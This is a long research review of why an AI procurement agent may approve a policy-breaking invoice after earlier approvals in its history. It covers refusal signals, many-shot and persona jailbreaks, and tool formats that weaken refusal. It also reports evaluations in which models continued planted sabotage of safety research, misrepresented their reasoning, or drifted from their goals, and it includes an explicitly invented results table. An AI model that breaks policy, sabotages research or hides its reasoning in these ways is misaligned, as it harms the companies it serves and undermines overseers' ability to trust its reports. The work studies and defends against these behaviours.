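Husieva and Alvarez's result is safer to generalise from because their sample was larger. Bullwinkel and colleagues have the cleaner comparison because they kept the reply constant, while Husieva and Alvarez's user messages changed from turn to turn. Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly. That alone would make harm easier to detect.

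Token position, the most visible difference, does affect the harmfulness signal, but the signal is not generally weaker in the reply than at the request. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both positions for three kinds of single-prompt attack. When the prompt assigned the model a character, the harmfulness signal was intact at the request, but the refusal signal was suppressed. When the prompt reworded the request, the harmfulness signal was suppressed there. In both cases the harmfulness signal was strong once the model was writing the reply. When the prompt disguised the request as code, there was little signal at the request and only a moderate one in the reply.

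The data the signal was fitted to probably explains more. Suppose that a harmful and a harmless request, each sent with no earlier conversation, differ by 1 unit along one axis of the activations. After a long conversation, they differ by 0.2 units along that axis and by 1 unit along another. A classifier fitted to requests without earlier conversation will measure only the 0.2 units, a drop of four-fifths. One fitted to requests after long conversations can use both axes, so it will measure a difference of √(0.2² + 1²), or about 1.02 units, slightly more than before.

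Both studies could then be right. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a classifier fitted to single turns, and they warn that it may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness between the training examples and the conversations. Husieva and Alvarez got their best separation from directions fitted to conversations, which often differed from the single-turn direction. But these directions may partly reflect the style of programs trying to extract an answer, because such programs produced the harmful conversations and not the harmless ones. The three methods produced directions that were only weakly to moderately similar, as we would expect if style contributed.

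Neither study varied earlier compliance while keeping the test request fixed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) came closer by putting a harmless question on the same topic, along with the model's answer, before a harmful request. A refusal-related signal crossed its threshold for 93.0% of harmful requests sent alone and 89.5% of those sent after the harmless exchange. One harmless answer therefore changed the signal little, but the test did not include harmful earlier compliance, as in the procurement agent's case.

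### Tool definitions and refusal

Some non-conversational parts of an agent's context weaken refusal even before the model has complied with any request. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent, and it refused 58% of them as a chatbot but 3% as an agent. To find the cause, they computed a refusal direction from chatbot inputs. They then measured how well this direction separated harmful requests from harmless rewrites as they added parts of the agent's context.

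| Context | AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 |
| Role description added | 0.933 |
| Instructions for using tools also added | 0.891 |
| Tool definitions also added | 0.740 |
| Same, with the definitions rewritten as plain text | 0.885 |
| Same, with the original format but meaningless words | 0.776 |
| Chatbot with padding of similar length | 0.916 |

Most of the loss came from the structured, machine-readable format of the tool definitions, and little came from their meaning or length. Pan and colleagues suggest that training has linked this format to taking action. When they subtracted the average change that the format caused in the activations, refusals rose from 5.0% to 47.5% at a moderate strength, but at twice that strength 77.5% of outputs were malformed.

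Their refusal direction compares harmful with harmless requests at the end of the prompt, so a lower score could mean less recognition of harm or less refusal. A further test suggests that recognition falls, at least in Llama. Pan and colleagues had the model judge whether each request was unsafe before it acted. This raised Llama's refusals only from 5.0% to 6.2% when the tool definitions were in their usual format, but to 72.2% when they were in plain text. GPT-5.4 mini refused more often with the usual format (66.4%) than with plain text (57.4%), so the format does not impair every model's judgement.

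In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about the same drop. Across eight open models, harmfulness remained easy to read from the activations when tools were present, but the signal had to be much stronger than without tools before the models refused. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of harmful requests in conversation, 39.5% when tools were visible but it had to answer in words, and 9.6% when told to use them. A system prompt that only described it as an agent had little effect.

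The two accounts are more similar than they seem. When Pan and colleagues fitted a new direction to agent inputs, the AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.834, recovering about half of the loss. As in the long conversations, some of the signal had moved away from the original direction.

If both versions of the procurement agent's transcript contain the same tool definitions, those definitions can't explain why approvals rise after the three small invoices. But if the tester measured the cold rate in an ordinary chat window without the tools, they would wrongly attribute a drop in refusals caused by the tools to earlier compliance.

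### Harm that refusal does not use

A signal in the activations may still have no influence on refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tested this in OLMo-3-7B with 42 pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless. For each pair, it copied activations from one request into the other, but only along k directions that carry moral content, and measured what fraction of the full effect this reproduced.

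| Directions copied (k) | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral content kept increasing the effect on judgement, while the effect on refusal levelled off after three directions. A single harmfulness direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal. The paper concludes that OLMo-3's refusal depends on a narrow harm signal and not on most of what the model uses to judge right and wrong. The evidence is only suggestive, because with 42 pairs the 95% interval for a direct comparison of judgement and refusal included zero (−0.07 to 0.39).

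In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, moral content reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusals and 0.79 of the effect on judgements, so the model's refusal draws on much more of what it represents. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were inconclusive, and those for GPT-OSS-20B were only correlational.

If refusal depends on one narrow signal, a conversation could weaken that signal and leave other evidence of harm untouched. The model would then fail to refuse, although a classifier fitted to the conversation would still detect harm and the model might condemn the request when asked. This explanation would reconcile the two conversation studies in a model like OLMo-3, but nobody has tested it on conversations in which the model had already complied.

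Like the refusal direction, a harmfulness direction computed from dangerous instructions may not respond to a missing signature. The tester should instead compute one from matched invoices with one and two signatures. The tester should also fit it separately to transcripts with and without the approvals, because otherwise a change in the signal's direction could be mistaken for a weaker signal.

### Which explanation each outcome favours

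The tester can then compare the version that only lists the small invoices with the version that has planted approvals. In each, the tester measures the signal of a breach at the end of the user's message and the refusal signal at the template tokens, just before the reply.

| Signal of a breach | Refusal signal | Explanation favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | A learned rule that such invoices are acceptable |
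| Unchanged | Weaker | A persona, consistency pressure or a general rule of complying |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Shallow refusal |

In the first case, the approvals have taught the agent that one signature is enough. A persona could have the same effect if the agent infers that it works at a company where nobody enforces the policy. Consistency pressure could too, if the agent plays down the breach to justify its earlier approvals, as people shift their opinions to justify having written an essay they disagreed with. If consistency pressure is the cause, the breach signal should recover when the log attributes the approvals to another agent.

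The second case fits a lax clerk who knows the rule and ignores it. It also matches Chua and colleagues' result for assigned characters and Zhong and Li's finding that a compliant persona can block refusal in late layers. But the same two readings would appear if the agent were acting to stay consistent or had learned to do whatever the user asks, so the tester needs the breadth and ownership tests to separate these explanations.

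In the third case, the agent was ready to refuse, but something at the start of its reply, such as a copied "Approved", prevented it. Chua and colleagues saw refusal signals return strongly during some harmful replies, but too late to change the outcome. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports an intact harm signal in models whose replies began with compliant words supplied by the experimenter, but it measured that signal before the reply began, so those words could not have affected it. The tester should therefore measure both the harm and refusal signals again after the agent's first few words.

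## Telling the explanations apart in a working agent

A company using a hosted model usually can't read the model's activations, but it can edit what the agent reads and count how often the agent approves. The four explanations predict different counts when a tester changes one feature of the procurement agent's history at a time.

In the table, "the effect" is the increase in approvals of the large invoice caused by the agent's earlier approvals. "Tested" predictions are supported by experiments on refusal. "Related" predictions are supported only by evidence from other behaviour, such as answers to factual questions. "Derived" predictions follow from the explanation but have no experimental support. The first five predictions for shallow refusal assume that the agent copies the openings of its earlier replies, because without this assumption the theory predicts no effect across turns.

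| What the tester changes | Learned rule | Persona | Consistency pressure | Shallow refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More earlier approvals | Effect grows, by less each time (tested) | Effect grows until the character is clear (related) | One approval has most of the effect (derived) | Effect grows as copying becomes likelier (derived) |
| The approvals come from another system | Little change (tested) | Smaller effect (derived) | Little or no effect (related) | Little change if wording and position stay the same (derived) |
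| Routine, correct work comes in between | Smaller effect (tested) | Smaller effect (tested) | Little change (derived) | Little change if the routine replies open the same way (derived) |
| A waiver covers the earlier approvals | Little change (derived) | Little or no effect (derived) | Smaller effect (derived) | Little change (derived) |
| The test request is forbidden but unrelated | Little or no effect (tested) | Effect remains (related) | Little or no effect (derived) | Effect remains if the reply can open the same way (derived) |
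| A new reply begins before the test request | Little change (derived) | Little change (derived) | Little change (derived) | Refusal mostly returns, unless the agent copies earlier openings (tested) |

Experiments on refusal support only six of the 24 predictions, and four of those six come from the learned-rule explanation. That explanation looks like the best supported partly because researchers have tested it the most. They have tested only one prediction of the persona explanation, using models whose prompt assigned them a character, so the result may not hold for a character that the agent has inferred.

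The waiver predictions are all derived. The consistency-pressure explanation predicts a smaller effect in the waiver case because the waiver does not cover the large invoice, so the agent can refuse that invoice without contradicting itself. For the learned-rule explanation, the table assumes a narrow rule that invoices with one signature get approved. A broad rule of doing whatever the user asks would also raise compliance with unrelated requests.

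### Checks before the tests

An agent may continue unsafe behavior because its system prompt tells it to follow precedent. Rodríguez Salgado had the seventeen models choose their next action with and without an instruction to stay consistent with the strategy in the log. After three unsafe actions and no such instruction, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose another unsafe action in 100 scenarios. With the instruction, they did so in 91% to 98% of them. After a log of safe actions, no model given the instruction chose an unsafe action in more than 8% of scenarios.

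These models were obeying their prompt, which is different from consistency pressure. A tester who finds a similar line in the procurement agent's prompt should remove it and repeat the comparison before looking for other causes.

The same experiment shows that a steep rise after a single approval isn't enough to identify consistency pressure. With the instruction in place, one unsafe action in the log raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate of unsafe choices from 4% to 100%. GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below after one unsafe action and reached 76% after two, while the rate rose gradually for two of the Qwen models. The curves are also rough, because each scenario got only one call. After three unsafe actions, Opus 4.7 chose another in 91% of scenarios in the main experiment but only about 70% in this one.

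The tester should keep the agent's real tools in every version, including the cold version. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the change in models' activations began as soon as tools were visible, before any instruction to call them.

The choice of test request also matters. Armstrong measured how much a fixed push along the shared yes/no direction changed a model's answer to each second question. This predicted how far the first answer would shift the second, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.95 in 19 of 20 models. The strength of the first answer's signal along that direction barely predicted the shift (−0.14 to 0.29). If refusals behave the same way, an unrelated request may show no effect because hardly any history could change the agent's response to it. The tester should therefore try several unrelated requests and confirm that the agent grants each one more often when prompted to act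 as a lax clerk.

For each change, the tester then measures

effect = log-odds(approves | approvals planted) − log-odds(approves | same invoices only listed)

Any added material, such as a waiver, has to appear in both versions.

### Results for the procurement agent

The following results are invented. In the last row, the employee asks the agent to approve an order above its spending limit instead of the large invoice.

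| History and test request | Approval rate, invoices only listed | Approval rate, approvals planted | Effect in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three approvals in the agent's own turns | 31% | 50% | 0.80 |
| The same three in another system's log | 31% | 48% | 0.72 |
| One approval in the agent's own turns | 30% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Twelve approvals in the agent's own turns | 33% | 71% | 1.60 |
| Three approvals, then the order above the limit | 19% | 20% | 0.06 |

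A narrow learned rule fits these numbers best. The approvals have almost as much effect when they come from another system's log as when they come from the agent's own turns. They have almost no effect on the order above the limit, whereas the earlier estimates for strict and lax clerks predicted a rise to 33% if the agent had inferred a lax character. The effect also grows steadily with the number of approvals. If evidence increases with the square root of that number, an effect of 0.80 after three approvals implies 0.46 after one and 1.60 after twelve, which is close to the results.

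A persona would have become the better explanation if approvals of the order above the limit had risen to about 33%, especially if the agent had also become more dismissive of financial controls when asked about them. A smaller rise, such as from 19% to 24%, would suggest a mixture of causes. On the earlier estimates, a lax clerk approves such orders 55 percentage points more often than a strict one, so a 5-point rise would mean the probability that the agent is playing a lax clerk had risen by 5/55, or about 0.09. The two clerks differ by 80 points on the large invoice, so the persona would account for about 7 of the 19 points by which approvals of that invoice rose. That is an upper limit, because a broad rule of complying could also have produced the rise from 19% to 24%.

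Evidence for consistency pressure would have appeared mainly in the second row. If the approvals had raised the rate only to 33% when they came from another system, most of their effect would have depended on the agent having given them itself. This evidence would have been stronger still if one approval had raised the rate to 48% and twelve had raised it only to 52%.

The results are less decisive about shallow refusal. An agent that was only copying "Approved" could have opened its reply to the order above the limit with the same word, so the lack of any rise there counts against copying. But the agent may also have opened differently because the request was different. Moving the verdict to the end of the planted replies would settle the question, since a rate near 31% would point to copying and a rate near 50% to the learned rule.

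All the numbers in the table could still come from a lax persona that appears only when the agent sees the invoice format. To check, the tester can present the order above the limit in that format. If the agent then approves the order more often, it has learned more than a rule about signatures.

### When "no difference" is informative

Two of the results that favour the learned rule are findings of little or no change, which take more runs to establish than a large effect does. With 100 runs per version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the agent's own approvals and another system's would be −0.47 to 0.63 in log-odds. The tester couldn't rule out that ownership explains half of the effect, because half is 0.40, which falls inside that interval. With 400 runs per version, the interval would be −0.20 to 0.36, which excludes 0.40.

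The agent also has to treat the other system's approvals as someone else's. A statement about authorship was enough in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment but had little effect in Khullar and colleagues', so changing a name in the log may not be enough. In the table, the tester therefore moves the approvals out of the agent's turns and quotes them in the user's message.

The tester can also use Khullar and colleagues' method to check whether the manipulation worked, by asking the agent in separate runs how risky the three approvals were. If the agent rates them as safer when they appear in its own turns, it is treating the two versions differently, and the small gap between 50% and 48% is good evidence against consistency pressure. If the ratings are the same, the agent may not have distinguished its own approvals from the other system's, and the result is weak evidence about the effect of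 ownership.

### What is known about long agent runs

Most studies of how agents respond to their own logs measure whether the agents keep to a goal or perform a task well, not whether they refuse requests, but the studies still show how a log can affect an agent that behaves well without one.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues had models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to reduce emissions. The group measured how far an agent had drifted from its goal:

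drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

When the agent has invested its whole budget, drift equals the share of the budget in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps, drift stayed at or very near zero for every model except GPT-4o-mini. Each of the other models then continued, for ten steps, a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently.

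However, the new agents inherited a portfolio as well as a transcript, so an agent that left the holdings alone would have scored as drifting. In a related experiment, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. Misunderstanding probably explains some of this, because GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included current holdings. It explains less about Qwen3-235B and Gemini, whose own trades usually increased the drift. A tester working with the procurement agent should reset the payment records between runs so that the planted approvals change only what the agent reads.

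Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents keep repeating their own past behavior. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change, and ran ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did.

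The two models that kept their old goal may have been under consistency pressure, or they may equally have been continuing a pattern. The test can't distinguish these explanations because no version had another model pursue the old goal first. Standard Gemini 2.5 Flash's behavior is particularly hard to explain by consistency pressure, because it took over another model's drift but dropped its own earlier goal as soon as the prompt changed.

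The group also could not predict drift from how well a model obeyed its system prompt. When a user message directly contradicted the prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the prompt more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, but it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. A procurement agent that reliably puts company policy above a user's wishes on single requests may still break that policy after reading a log of earlier violations.

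Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while facing pressure to treat the sickest first. When models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had given in to this pressure, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably. Menon and colleagues suspect this is because ordering a queue is simpler than managing a fund, but they also list differences in simulation length and the models' own values as possible reasons. An effect measured when an agent handles invoices may therefore not appear when the same agent handles supplier contracts.

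### Copying earlier actions and reasoning

Agents can also copy their earlier output when it no longer helps. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, February 2026) examined attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. Tokens in a new reply attended unusually strongly to tokens at about the same position in earlier replies. As the history grew, attention to the models' own earlier replies increased, while attention to the user's messages stayed roughly level.

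An agent that copies openings would show this pattern, because the first words of its new reply would draw on the first words of the old ones. But attention weights alone do not show what caused an output, and the group's figures are averages over every attention head in the final layer.

Performance on eight tasks, including mazes and online shopping, gives some further support. Qwen3-8B scored an average of 54.4 with its full history and 68.9 when the software waited until the history reached twelve exchanges and then cut it back to the latest one each time. GPT-4o-mini improved from 64.6 to 71.1. Cutting the history also gives the model less text to read and removes old observations, so removing the agent's own actions may not be the only cause of the higher scores. For the procurement agent, the version in which the user lists the small invoices is a cleaner comparison because it removes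 the approvals but keeps the information.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (March 2026), found similar copying in reasoning. They gave models problems in pieces over several turns, or with wrong details that the user later corrected. On problems that the models usually solved when given all the information at once, GPT-4o, acting as judge, traced 70% to 90% of the wrong final answers to the models' earlier replies. Final answers resembled the preceding reply about as closely when they were right as when they were wrong, so the models seemed to carry over good and bad reasoning alike.

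We should expect some resemblance when both replies address the same problem. The earlier replies were also always the model's own, so we can't tell from this result whether a learned pattern or consistency pressure is responsible. And these models were revising one answer, whereas the procurement agent has to make a new decision about the large invoice.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents in long tool-using runs, reports how often an agent that first refuses a dangerous request later carries it out under continued pressure. The rate was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. If every model strongly tended to stay consistent with its earlier acts, refusals should be hard to reverse in all of them, and the two higher rates suggest they are not. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmark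 follows agents after a refusal, while the procurement agent's problem begins with compliance.

### Whether planted histories are a fair test

Planting approvals lets the tester control the agent's history, but the agent may respond differently to a history it did not produce. Safety evaluators face the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of models working as research agents inside an AI company. In the continuation evaluations, a separate model writes realistic runs in which an agent begins to sabotage safety research. The institute cuts these runs at various points and gives them to the tested model as its task history. The tested model may then expose and correct the sabotage or actively continue it.

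Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models on research tasks without a planted history. The history therefore seems to have affected three of them, but the institute calls the evidence from continuations "less direct" because a model may never encounter such a context in real use. It still considers the tests useful because one model may inherit another's work, and because a model that is prone to continue sabotage may also be prone to start it. The institute says the link between continuing and starting sabotage remains unclear.

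Asking the procurement agent why it approved the invoice may not settle the matter, because its answer could misrepresent its reasoning. In the evaluations, when the planted history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model's visible output misrepresented its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

A model that notices its earlier messages were planted may behave better than it would after its own misconduct. To measure how often models notice, Wang and colleagues ran continuation tests and then asked each model whether it had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly denied writing 88% of the planted histories.

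That figure is less informative than it seems, because accuracy also depends on how a model treats messages that it really wrote:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of planted messages disowned + share of own messages accepted)

In the experiments on trivial preferences, Opus 4.5 disowned about 35% of planted reasoning and none of its own, for a balanced accuracy of about 68%, where 50% is chance. In the continuation tests, it disowned 88% of planted misconduct, but Wang and colleagues had no control for comparison because they couldn't easily get the model to produce serious misconduct of its own. Its balanced accuracy there would be 94% if it accepted all of its own messages, but only 50% if it disowned 88% of any misconduct, whoever wrote it. Theеsecond case is a real possibility, because Opus 4.6 disowned almost every earlier turn on software tasks, including most of its own successful work.

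Where the text is planted also matters. When Wang and colleagues planted the start of Opus 4.5's current reply, the model identified the text as foreign but followed it anyway in 28% of trials, and abandoned the planted preference without identifying the text in 12%. When they planted an earlier turn, the figures were 4% and 28%, respectively. A test of shallow refusal that starts the agent's reply may therefore be distorted differently from a test of earlier approvals, so comparing the sizes of their effects directly could mislead.

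Planting could also exaggerate the effect. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models are less certain of what comes next after text they did not write, and they warn that behaviour after planted text is not the model's natural behaviour. If this uncertainty extends to decisions, it would push any approval rate towards 50%, so it could explain a rise from 31% to 50%. It could not take the rate to 71%, so the result with twelve approvals is evidence that uncertainty alone does not explain the effect, whatever the shape of the curve. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose transcripts mix their own text with large amounts of tool output.

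Approvals written by the tester are more likely to hide consistency pressure than to exaggerate it. Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient towards actions they had really produced, so a test with such approvals could miss the effect that the second row of the results is supposed to detect. Using saved approvals in the agent's own words avoids most of this problem.

The tester can then check the saved approvals against live sessions in which the agent processes the three small invoices afresh. Suppose it approves all three in 90% of the live sessions. If the saved approvals are typical, it should approve the large invoice in half of those sessions. In the other 10%, it could approve the large invoice anywhere from never to always, so its approval rate for that invoice over all live sessions should be between 45% and 55%. A rate of 65% would mean that the saved approvals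 understate the effect of the agent's own conduct, and a rate of 35% would mean that they overstate it.

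## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

Once a company knows why the procurement agent approves the large invoice, it can change what the agent reads or retrain the model behind it. A company that rents a hosted model usually can't retrain it. Either remedy should reduce the influence of the earlier approvals without disrupting legitimate work. Counting approvals of the large invoice isn't enough to test this, because an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

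Moving to a larger model is not a reliable fix. When the system prompt included an instruction to stay consistent with a log of unsafe actions, GPT-5.4 chose another unsafe action in 93% of Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios, while GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version, did so in 7%.

### Training on histories that end in refusal

If the agent has learned from its transcript to approve single-signature invoices, the company can train the model on transcripts whose last reply breaks the earlier pattern. Ackerman and Panickssery did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). In these transcripts, an assistant answered harmful questions or insulted the user for 8 to 65 exchanges, then refused or stayed polite in one final exchange. The loss covered only the last reply, so training did not make the bad replies more probable. In half of these transcripts, the bad exchanges were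 inside the user's message, under invented speaker labels. They also included ordinary conversations and number puzzles, for a total of about 4,000 examples.

After 48 harmful exchanges, two judge models rated 54% and 56% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 98% for the retrained model. After 48 insulting exchanges, the original model scored 3% to 4% and the retrained model 97% to 100%. The short histories are closer to the procurement agent's case. Four harmful answers hardly affected either model, but four insults lowered the original model's score to 58%, while the retrained model stayed at 98%.

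Retraining had a small drawback. In long, ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's reply 52% to 59% of the time and the retrained model's only 18% to 23%. The retrained model explained less and used fewer lists, though the judges found its replies just as appropriate when they saw them alone. The retrained model also refused fewer harmless requests that look dangerous, and it learned a new task from examples as well as before.

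Anil and colleagues found that safety training lowered a model's starting probability of complying but did not slow its learning from further demonstrations. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment, training flattened the learning curve, and on some datasets the curve no longer rose. They attribute this to the training transcripts that used invented labels, without which the training did not generalise. Training can therefore reduce how much each harmful demonstration raises the probability of complying, which protects best in long transcripts.

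This success does not show that the original problem was a learned rule, because a model trained on transcripts in which an assistant complies 48 times and then refuses also learns other things. It learns that past compliance is weak evidence of the assistant's character, and that the assistant may refuse even when this contradicts its earlier acts. A company that trains its own agent this way should include transcripts in which a breach is followed by a correctly signed invoice and the agent approves it. Otherwise the model could learn to refuse whatever follows a breach.

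### One refusal, placed last

A company that can't retrain the model can put a counterexample in the transcript. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose SafeEnd, which adds one fixed exchange after the real request, consisting of a harmful request and a refusal. Across four kinds of attack and two sets of harmful requests, SafeEnd lowered the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 2.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 1.9% in Qwen2.5-7B.

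Needless refusals rose slightly on two standard tests. Llama's rate went from 9.0% to 9.2% on the first and from 8.0% to 8.4% on the second, while Qwen's went from 19.3% to 19.7% and from 1.6% to 3.2%. But those tests use stock collections of harmless prompts, so they don't measure how often the added refusal would block a legitimate request after a long history of compliance.

Chen and colleagues reason that each harmful demonstration acts like a small step of harmful fine-tuning. As they added demonstrations, the activations for a fixed harmful request drifted steadily away from the region linked to refusal. They argue that the final refusal supplies a step in the opposite direction:

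shift at the request ≈ shift from harmful demonstrations + shift from the refusal

This derivation has a gap. The models process text from left to right, so text placed after the request can't change the activations at the request, only later ones, such as those at the start of the reply.

Fading evidence explains the results better. On one set of requests, many-shot attacks on Llama succeeded 63.5% of the time without the refusal, 58.0% with it at the start of the context, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. In the earlier example, with a discount of 0.8 per step, 32 harmful demonstrations leave 5.0 units of evidence for complying. One more step shrinks that to 4.0, so a final refusal must count as much as about four ordinary demonstrations to cancel it. A refusal could plausibly count that much, because an assistant that complies with everything would almost never refuse.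 Chen and colleagues did not try placing the refusal just before the request, so it is unclear whether the refusal must come after the request or only near the end.

SafeEnd also stopped attacks that contain no long list of demonstrations. Gradual escalation over several turns succeeded against Llama 77.0% of the time without SafeEnd and 0% of the time with it. The model could infer a strict character from a refusal placed last, stay consistent with that refusal, or copy its opening words, so the refusal could help whatever the cause.

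### Keeping the character steady

If a model refuses less because it has inferred that its own character is lax, the lasting remedy is to train a character that withstands contrary evidence. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) began with about ten first-person statements of a character's values. A larger model wrote replies in character, and preference optimisation taught a small model to favour those replies over its own. The small model then wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations in character and was trained on them.

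To test the result, the group had the original model write the first reply in a conversation and the trained one write the second. A classifier then predicted which of 11 characters had written the second reply. For Llama-3.1-8B, its F1 score, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.79 after the preference stage alone and 0.95 after the full training. The trained model thus kept its character after one earlier reply that didn't fit it. The group reports little loss of general ability, though Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of truthfulness fell by about seven points with two benign characters. The group measured style and values, not refusal, so the results apply only indirectly to the procurement agent.

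In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-27B not to infer a persona from biographical facts. They recorded its answers to questions with no such facts in context, then trained it to give the same answers after facts about Hitler. Training on 200 of these pairs, mixed with 200 ordinary examples, stopped the model from adopting any of 44 personas, 43 of which were not in the training data. Because this method trains a model to match the answers it gives without earlier context, it can at best return the procurement agent to the 20% approval rate it had without that context.

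Setting a minimum value on the assistant axis, as Lu and colleagues do, would probably help less, because a model playing a lax assistant can still look like a normal Assistant on that axis.

A company could instead explain why the agent was right to approve the earlier invoices. The closest evidence comes from training and is mixed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on insecure code with a stated educational purpose avoided broad misalignment, but still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the explanation. A later prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class brought back some misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, models trained with one such explanation never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so 90% of the time when the explanation was included again.

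A stated reason may therefore confine a behaviour to similar contexts without removing it. If a note says that the finance director waived the second signature because a manager was away, the agent might require that signature on the next invoice but still approve invoices without it whenever a message mentions an absent manager. The note must also be true, so if nobody waived the signature, the company can only say that the approvals were mistakes.

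### Weakening the hold of earlier acts

If the agent approves the large invoice to stay consistent with its own earlier approvals, the company can move those approvals out of the agent's turns and present them as another system's, as the tester did. Leaving them in the agent's turns and changing only the named author is less reliable, because the evidence on such labels is mixed. The stated author made little difference in Khullar and colleagues' experiments, but in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models scored text higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's. Once the approvals are moved, the agent may wrongly tell an auditor that it didn't make them, so the company has to keep the true log elsewhere.

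Changing a model's internal representation of which text it wrote is harder. Ackerman and Panickssery tried adding directions to the activations to mark the assistant's text, but this either did nothing or disrupted ordinary use. Removing the shared yes/no direction that Armstrong found also altered some unrelated answers. Wan and colleagues instead use preference pairs to train agents to copy their past output less.

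Inviting the agent to reconsider takes almost no effort, but it may not work. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a user argue for a wrong answer with growing insistence, then tried several ways to undo the effect. The experiment tested seven open models on two sets of 500 factual questions, giving 14 pairs of model and question set. A pair counted as restored if the model's answers nearly matched those it gave with no conversation history.

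| Attempted repair | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user withdraws the claim | 2 |
| The model checks its answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the history | 11 |
| A reconstruction of the facts replaces the history | 12 |
| Deletion of the history | 14 |

The last result is almost guaranteed, because deletion leaves nearly the same text as the comparison. Partial deletion is more informative. In five badly affected pairs, the history added 0.462 to the probability of the wrong answer. It still added 0.408 without the most insistent turn, and the increase disappeared only when all the insistent turns were deleted. Deleting only the agent's latest approval might therefore help little.

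The experiment used factual questions, and the history contained both the user's pressure and the model's replies. Shnaidman notes that the experiment can't show which caused the lasting effect. A request for review may work better when the model can see a clear rule, as it often did with Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing chatbots.

Adding evidence can also help without deleting any history. When Shnaidman kept the full history but added trusted evidence, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. That is an upper limit, since the evidence came from the answer key. For the procurement agent, this would mean putting the two-signature rule and the number of signatures beside the large invoice. A reminder at the top of the session may become less effective over time. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that a protective system prompt weakened as the context grew and could end up worse than no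 such prompt.

The most thorough option is to have a fresh instance of the model judge the large invoice without seeing the history. Khullar and colleagues recommend using a new context to judge an agent's actions. In one of their settings, a model was five times more likely to approve a code patch that followed a malicious instruction when the patch was presented as its own work.

### Strengthening refusal throughout a reply

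If refusal depends on the first few words, training has to make the model resist harmful text later in the reply as well. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* does this with a schedule called Staged-Competence. It ranks each pair of safe and harmful replies by how the untrained model answers the same request:

margin = similarity of its answer to the safe reply − similarity to the harmful reply

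Training moves in three stages from pairs with large margins, which are easier, to pairs with small ones, and harder pairs are added gradually within each stage. After each stage, the current model replaces p₀, the reference model in the preference loss. This probably helps because the training signal fades once the model has moved far from p₀, and a new reference restores it. Replacing the reference can't explain all of the safety improvement, because an older method that also does this but shuffles the pairs within each stage improved safety less.

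The study measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in a harmful reply. Between positions 20 and 100, standard training lowered it by 3.3 on average, which made the typical token about 27 times less likely. Training with the schedule lowered it by 9.0 on average, making the typical token about 8,000 times less likely.

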